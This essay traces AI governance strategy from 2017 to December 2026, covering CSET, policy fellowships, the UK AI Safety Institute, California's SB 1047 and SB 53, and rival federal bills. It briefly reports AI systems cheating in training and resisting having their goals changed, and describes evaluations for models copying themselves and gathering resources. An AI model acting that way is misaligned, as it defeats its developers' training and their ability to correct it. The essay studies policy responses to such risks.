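The same pattern continued after 2024. In July 2025 CSET brought together researchers, officials and company employees to discuss what would happen if AI took over most AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the participants with strong views formed two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, and the other expected it to level off much earlier. More data might not resolve the disagreement, because the groups had different assumptions about how AI research works and would interpret the same evidence differently. Participants still broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that this possibility justified preparing now.

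In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that Khan had joined, wrote that the AI policy community "lacks a consensus strategy" for the risks of rapidly improving AI. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to "pace" AI development. IFP was not certain that this would do more good than harm, but it thought the government should make pacing possible.

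*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out IFP's proposals and the conditions each had to meet. Each proposal had to be cheap, or clearly useful for other reasons, even if AI never automated its own research. It also had to target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and not create a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

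Flynn had looked for robust recommendations in a similar spirit and found three or four. Nine years later, IFP found 23, partly because it used a lower standard. Seven of the 23 measures are meant to increase the American lead over China, partly through tighter export controls. Someone who thinks such measures make a race more dangerous would expect to regret them more than a little. The measures with the best claim to be robust are those that give the government information, such as incident reports, and those that would also help against ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics.

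### Flynn's five questions in 2026

Flynn gave five examples of policy questions that nobody could yet answer well: whether intellectual property protection in machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, whether governments should spend more on AI research, how they should regulate autonomous weapons, and whether AI developers should face strict liability for accidents.

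Courts have done more about intellectual property than strategists have. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that companies had made fair use of copyrighted books when they trained language models on them, though one judge thought such training would often be illegal. Authors had brought these cases to protect their work and income. The judges had to interpret existing law, so they did not address Flynn's question of which law would make the arrival of advanced AI go better. In 2023 Muehlhauser thought a stricter rule on training data might usefully slow AI down, but he had not made it a priority to find out whether it would. Strategists still show no sign of agreeing.

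Competition with China has drawn more attention to the idea of a national laboratory, but IFP's list does not include one. IFP would instead strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models, with at least $84 million a year and staff stationed inside the leading companies. In his 2023 post, Muehlhauser also considered a national research cloud, a more modest proposal that would give many scientists access to computing power. He guessed that it would be unhelpful because it would let more people train dangerous models. Conceptual work has clarified the arguments about a national project, as the example with Dafoe's three perspectives showed, but it has not brought experts to agreement.

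Public research funding is the clearest case in which analysis changed someone's mind. In 2022 Muehlhauser weakly favoured more American spending on AI research. A year later, recent analyses had persuaded him that it would probably do slightly more harm than good, partly because it would leave less time before transformative AI arrived. He added that more analysis could change his mind again. His reversal illustrates sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms, and shows why research did not reliably establish which direction to take.

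Part of the funding question has become easier since people divided it by what the money is for. Muehlhauser wanted the government to fund research on safety and on protecting AI models from theft. Fist and colleagues want two federal research agencies to fund ways of verifying how a rival uses its chips, a field with barely 50 people. An expert who opposes faster AI progress can support both proposals.

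Broad support among governments has not led to binding rules on autonomous weapons. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal force. Talks among 128 countries will continue until 2028, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc 2026). Meanwhile, armies have begun using AI to help select targets. Strategists had doubts too, as Flynn had heard tentative arguments that campaigning against these weapons might be harmful. But the immediate obstacle in Geneva was a rule that allowed one country to block the rest, and clearer research questions would not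 have removed it.

Strict liability means that a victim does not have to prove negligence. The European Union has moved partway towards it by revising a product liability law from 1985. The revised law covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, though victims must still show that a product was defective. Muehlhauser wanted American law to make developers' liability clearer, particularly when a company's poor security leads to harm. Clear liability is a more modest aim than strict liability, and more people can support it. The European revision mainly updated consumer law and does not settle the strategic question of how strict liability would affect the arrival of transformative AI.

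### What became of the robust recommendations

Flynn had exempted three recommendations, and tentatively a fourth, from his advice to wait. Governments have followed them to very different degrees.

Support for safety research is now very broad. GovAI's respondents agreed that a significant fraction of AI companies' employees should work on safety (average score 1.7), and IFP wants the government to help pay for the computing power those employees use. But Muehlhauser warned that funding loosely defined safety research could make matters worse if it advanced AI's abilities faster than the methods for controlling them. A government therefore needs technical knowledge to choose the right projects, even when it follows a widely supported recommendation.

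The common good principle was easier to adopt and has had less effect. In May 2019, 42 countries, including the United States, endorsed the OECD's AI principles, the first of which is that AI should benefit people and the planet. Both sides in almost any of the disputes above could claim to follow that principle.

Governments have not avoided an arms race, despite some limited US–China agreements. IFP's proposals reflect the present compromise by seeking both to extend the American lead and to use talks with China to prepare joint guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI. Whether these aims support each other depends on how China reacts to efforts to extend the American lead.

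Flynn tentatively suggested a joint research project between governments, but it has not appeared in the form he imagined. In 2023 Muehlhauser thought the world needed global regulation but had seen no proposal for a new international institution that was both feasible and effective. He expected more from one country acting first and then persuading others to join. IFP has a smaller proposal, for national AI institutes to work together on safety guidelines and verification. Its plan for CAISI is closer to the alternative Brundage suggested to Flynn in 2017, that governments subsidise existing developers that open themselves to inspection.

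### Acting on provisional answers

In a 2025 review of Open Philanthropy's work, Berger and Oehlsen saw more agreement than before about some of the worst risks, and new evidence about them. AI systems had begun to cheat in training and to resist having their goals changed, so researchers could study behaviour they had previously only predicted. But Berger and Oehlsen still found "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about how quickly AI would progress and what different policies would do.

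They described an iterative approach rather than concluding that Open Philanthropy should wait. The organisation would try several theories of how to reduce risk and adapt its strategy as it learned. A funder can find out within a few years whether a new test detects dangerous behaviour or whether a legislature adopts a proposal, but it cannot observe whether a grant has made a catastrophe slightly less likely. Trial and error will therefore not settle most of the questions about aims that divided Muehlhauser's colleagues.

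Open Philanthropy also deliberately funds disagreement. It funded two groups whose studies gave conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier, and it gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views. But Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments already had many policy measures they could and should use to reduce the worst risks.

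## Policy work that did not wait

Open Philanthropy began paying for policy advice six years before Berger and Oehlsen took that view. If Flynn was right that most policy work depended on clearing the research bottleneck, work that began earlier should have stalled or done harm.

### A think tank for officials' questions

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to launch CSET at Georgetown University. That was $11 million a year, well above the $6.6 million Farquhar estimated for all spending on AI safety in 2016. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, he said that demand for policy analysis on AI had grown much faster than supply. He wanted CSET to keep pace with policymakers' needs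 before it turned to other technologies.

Flynn thought researchers did not yet know what to recommend, while Matheny thought officials had questions that too few people were answering. An analyst can answer some of those questions, such as how many AI specialists China trains, without first deciding whether faster AI progress is good for the world.

Open Philanthropy had doubts about funding CSET. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it warned that useful advice might be premature because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative. It also feared that CSET might draw attention to AI and prompt regulation too early. Flynn had the same worries, and Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, had commented on Flynn's draft. Open Philanthropy went ahead because it expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved, and thought the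 details of that action would matter a great deal. It also believed that national security officials often confused technological superiority with safety, and hoped that better advice would make them pay more attention to accidents and arms races.

By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, had produced over 120 reports and had raised more than $100 million for the years to 2025. Matheny left that year for the White House and later became chief executive of RAND. Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support if he left, but in August 2021 it recommended almost $39 million more. Flynn had also moved to CSET from Oxford, where, according to Brookings, he was founding assistant director of the governance centre.

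Whether CSET did harm depends largely on the effects of the export controls that its chip studies supported. Open Philanthropy had wanted to temper the pursuit of superiority, but the controls served it. CSET's work did the kind of damage Flynn feared if the controls made a race more dangerous. But if they held back a reckless competitor, following his advice to wait would have delayed something useful.

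### Placing people in government

CSET also aimed to prepare staff and students for important policy jobs, and several fellowships had only that purpose. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser recommended the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship to people who did not yet know much about the policy process. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

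Horizon's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement, reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026. It adds that a large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service. These figures do not measure what the fellows achieved in their jobs. AI strategists also did not invent the method of placing fellows in policy jobs. TechCongress, a separate programme that places technologists in Congress, was already on its 16th cohort in 2026, with 15 fellows, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

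Flynn could claim the fellowships as a success, since they put people in the kind of government posts he had recommended. *How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well* gives a similar history, in which people first worked out the concepts, then built skills and organisations such as CSET from about 2016 to 2021, and were ready to bring in many more people when AI attracted wide attention from 2022. On this account, much of the work before large language models may have had little direct effect, but it prepared people for what came later.

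Once people have policy jobs, it is difficult for them to wait. A congressional aide has to brief a senator on the bill that comes up this month, and a fellow with a two-year placement cannot hold back until the strategic picture is clear. CSET promised "practical policy options" from the beginning. These organisations followed Flynn's career advice but ignored his advice on timing. It is doubtful that anyone could have followed both for long, because advisers gain influence by being useful, which usually means answering the questions they are asked.

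Preparing without acting also wastes the preparation of people who leave before an opportunity comes. Suppose 100 people had taken Flynn's advice in 2017 and a tenth of those remaining had left the field each year. After five years, about when ChatGPT appeared, 59 would have been available. If the opportunity had come after 15 years, only 21 would have been left.

A powerful position does not guarantee results either. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days and she left the board. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, campaigning mainly on pandemic prevention. He lost the Democratic primary, even though a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him.

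### The window of 2023

Flynn had expected a short period of rapid mobilisation to begin once researchers had found a direction. ChatGPT came first, and politicians wanted proposals whether or not researchers felt ready. In May 2023 Altman himself suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", which Toby Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023, recommends that developers run two kinds of test. The first checks whether a model could do something very dangerous, such as break into computer systems, help someone acquire weapons or copy itself to other machines. The second checks whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security.

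The co-authors include Dafoe, Garfinkel and Leung. Garfinkel and Leung were the reviewers Flynn had asked to explain what disentanglement looked like, so the field had clearly trained some of the people involved. The field's ideas contributed less directly. Earlier work had described the disasters that the tests were meant to catch, but the Alignment Research Center, a technical group, had already tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and gather resources before OpenAI released it in March. The tests also avoided the old disputes, since people with different fears could all use the results.

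"Frontier AI Regulation", by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, followed in July and dealt with the law. It gives three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. It proposes that governments have registration and reporting rules that let them see what developers are doing, a process for setting safety standards, and enforcement powers, which might include licensing.

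This paper owes more to strategy research. Brundage and Leung were among its authors, as were Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager, who had worked on models of competition between developers. They produced a detailed proposal about eight months after ChatGPT's release, which would have been difficult without people who already knew the subject. But experts still disagreed about basic aims, so the bottleneck in Flynn's sense remained.

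Berger and Oehlsen credit several organisations, including Anthropic, the evaluation group METR and the British government, with developing the "if-then" structure that many company safety policies now use. For example, if a model turns out to be able to help make a biological weapon, its developer must protect it against theft before going further. Because the rule depends on testing the model, people can agree to it while disagreeing about when, or whether, the dangerous ability will appear.

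### Britain and California

The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. It chose as leader Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". In November the government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

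The institute's work closely resembles what Shevlane and colleagues had proposed, and Leung went to work there. But politicians and an investor from outside the field supplied the money and urgency. Creating the institute early was also fairly safe, because it mainly produces information and cannot forbid a release, and the government can change its purpose. In 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused its work on security and crime.

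In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

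Newsom then sought advice on regulating advanced AI from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. None of the three came from the small strategy field that Flynn had described. The group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency and evidence. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law that September, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

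The research contributed indirectly to SB 53. Companies had adopted if-then policies partly because safety researchers developed them, and the law then required companies to publish such policies. Advocates also persisted, and Encode, a group founded by young activists, sponsored both bills. Berger and Oehlsen had listed SB 53 among the proposals they found valuable.

Flynn feared that an early mistake would be hard to reverse. With SB 1047, the outcome seems to have been milder. Its failure exposed the objections, and a second attempt, SB 53, met some of them. But SB 53 is a weaker law. It does not require the ability to shut a model down, and whether it applies still depends on the size of the training run, despite Newsom's complaint about smaller models.

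### Criticism of the network

Meanwhile, journalists began to ask who was paying the new experts. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He warned that the network might crowd out other concerns about AI and benefit leading companies with ties to it. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

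Lazzaro (2023), writing in *Fortune*, called this influence covert. That word is too strong, because Muehlhauser had publicly recommended the programme two years earlier. Still, a voter who phoned a senator's office was unlikely to know who paid the aide who answered.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the funder had no say in choosing, training or placing its fellows. His reply appears in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile account in a conservative magazine. Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which also provided its initial $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Levine's reply addresses direct control,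 but a funder could still shape the advice officials receive by supporting organisations that already share its outlook.

The AI researcher Deborah Raji objected more specifically that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. The strength of her objection depends on where the law sets its threshold. If a licence costs $1 million in audits and paperwork, it adds 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 10% to the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting the cheaper model avoids most of this unfairness, though such exemptions become riskier as compute needs fall.

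Some people inside the movement had the opposite complaint. In a discussion under *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who wrote that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they might lose influence. If she was right, holding positions of influence discouraged people from using them. Flynn's plan to build influence first did not address this danger.

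### Congress in 2026

A lack of proposals was not the main reason federal legislation stalled after 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how states continued to pass their own laws despite the Trump administration's hostility to regulation. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that opponents of regulation spent a year disrupting executive orders, trying to override state laws and delaying a federal framework. Illinois passed its own bill in the meantime.

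In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have required outside audits of leading developers but overridden certain state laws. DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports early opposition to the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that 11 AI bills had passed committee between the start of summer and mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

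A summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents then changed the politics. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent evaluations, and asked it not to override stronger state laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies as well as AI safety groups, so AI strategists were no longer the only people asking for such rules.

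By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
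| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Safety rules | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Binding federal standards |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Limits on the pace of development | None directly | None directly | The regulator may limit how fast capabilities grow |

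The bills' basic design, like that of "Frontier AI Regulation", combines standards, information for the government and enforcement. In 2019 Hadfield and Jack Clark of OpenAI proposed that governments license private bodies to oversee AI companies, an idea close to the independent verification organisations in two of the bills. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act resemble the Institute for Progress's proposal for CAISI. These similarities don't prove that congressional staff copied the researchers, but the ideas were available when the staff needed them.

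The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and it could in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

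Passing the wrong law first is also risky. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He feared the bill would close the policy window and prevent stronger regulation later. The forum reader with inside knowledge had raised the same danger in objecting to Flynn's advice to wait.

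### Too many researchers

By 2025 some advocates were arguing the opposite of Flynn's diagnosis. The most detailed case came from Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator. The Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* lists him as director of the advocacy group, which in April 2025 published a model bill on testing advanced AI. In his seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed.

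Green-Lowe thought the central problem was that AI companies gain most of the benefit from releasing a model early but bear only part of the harm. He argued that people already understood this well enough and that only political effort could change it. He accepted that abstract research is vital when a field is new but thought researchers had largely finished that work. He could therefore agree with Flynn about 2017 and still reject the same advice eight years later. He also had a direct interest in this conclusion, since the first post was partly an appeal for donations to his organisation.

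He offered a calculation to show how little certainty regulation needs. If a law has a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, its expected benefit is

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1 million = $1 trillion.

Green-Lowe put the industry's cost of complying with his group's proposals at about $1 billion a year. The calculation assumes that the law cannot raise the risk. If the law instead lowers the risk of those deaths by 0.1 percentage points with probability *p*, and otherwise raises it by the same amount, the expected benefit is (2*p* − 1) × $1 trillion, which exceeds $1 billion when *p* is above 50.05%. Whether the law helps or harms therefore matters far more than the cost of compliance, and as much as it did in 2017. Green-Lowe argued that requiring a second opinion before the release of a powerful model is very unlikely to make things worse. That is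 plausible for an audit, but much less so for a national AI project.

Critics of training programmes made a related complaint the same year. They counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, but only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. In a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the skills most in demand were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement, though the survey covers only a small group of insiders. One experienced recruiter replied that it is easier to teach a technical person to manage than a manager the technical subject.

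Companies also appear to neglect measures they already know about. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk, gave the best company 35%. A company that copied every good practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. The best company could gain those 24 points without any new ideas. But the remaining 41 points are for things that no company does properly, and the rating cannot show how much of that requires more research.

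The best answer to Green-Lowe is that the ratio of researchers to advocates does not show which group is scarcer. Suppose output is *R*<sup>*a*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* the number of advocates and *a* the importance of research. The best share of researchers is then *a*. If *a* is 0.75, the best ratio is three researchers for each advocate. If *a* is 0.25, reversing that ratio would raise output by about 73%. Green-Lowe's figure supports his conclusion only for someone who already thinks advocacy matters more.

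Counting jobs also misses how people move between them. Leung, Khan and Buchanan all did research before they advised or worked in governments. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that little is known about where most research fellows end up. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes and may not be typical.

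Green-Lowe's own examples point to a more specific shortage. He describes "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has worked out in detail and that have no political champion. Advocates could provide the champion, but working out the details is research, and it is the stage Leung had found missing from Flynn's argument in 2017.

The SAFE AI Act would make that kind of research more urgent. It would let a regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", but someone would still have to decide how to measure capabilities, how much growth to allow and how to catch a company that cheats.
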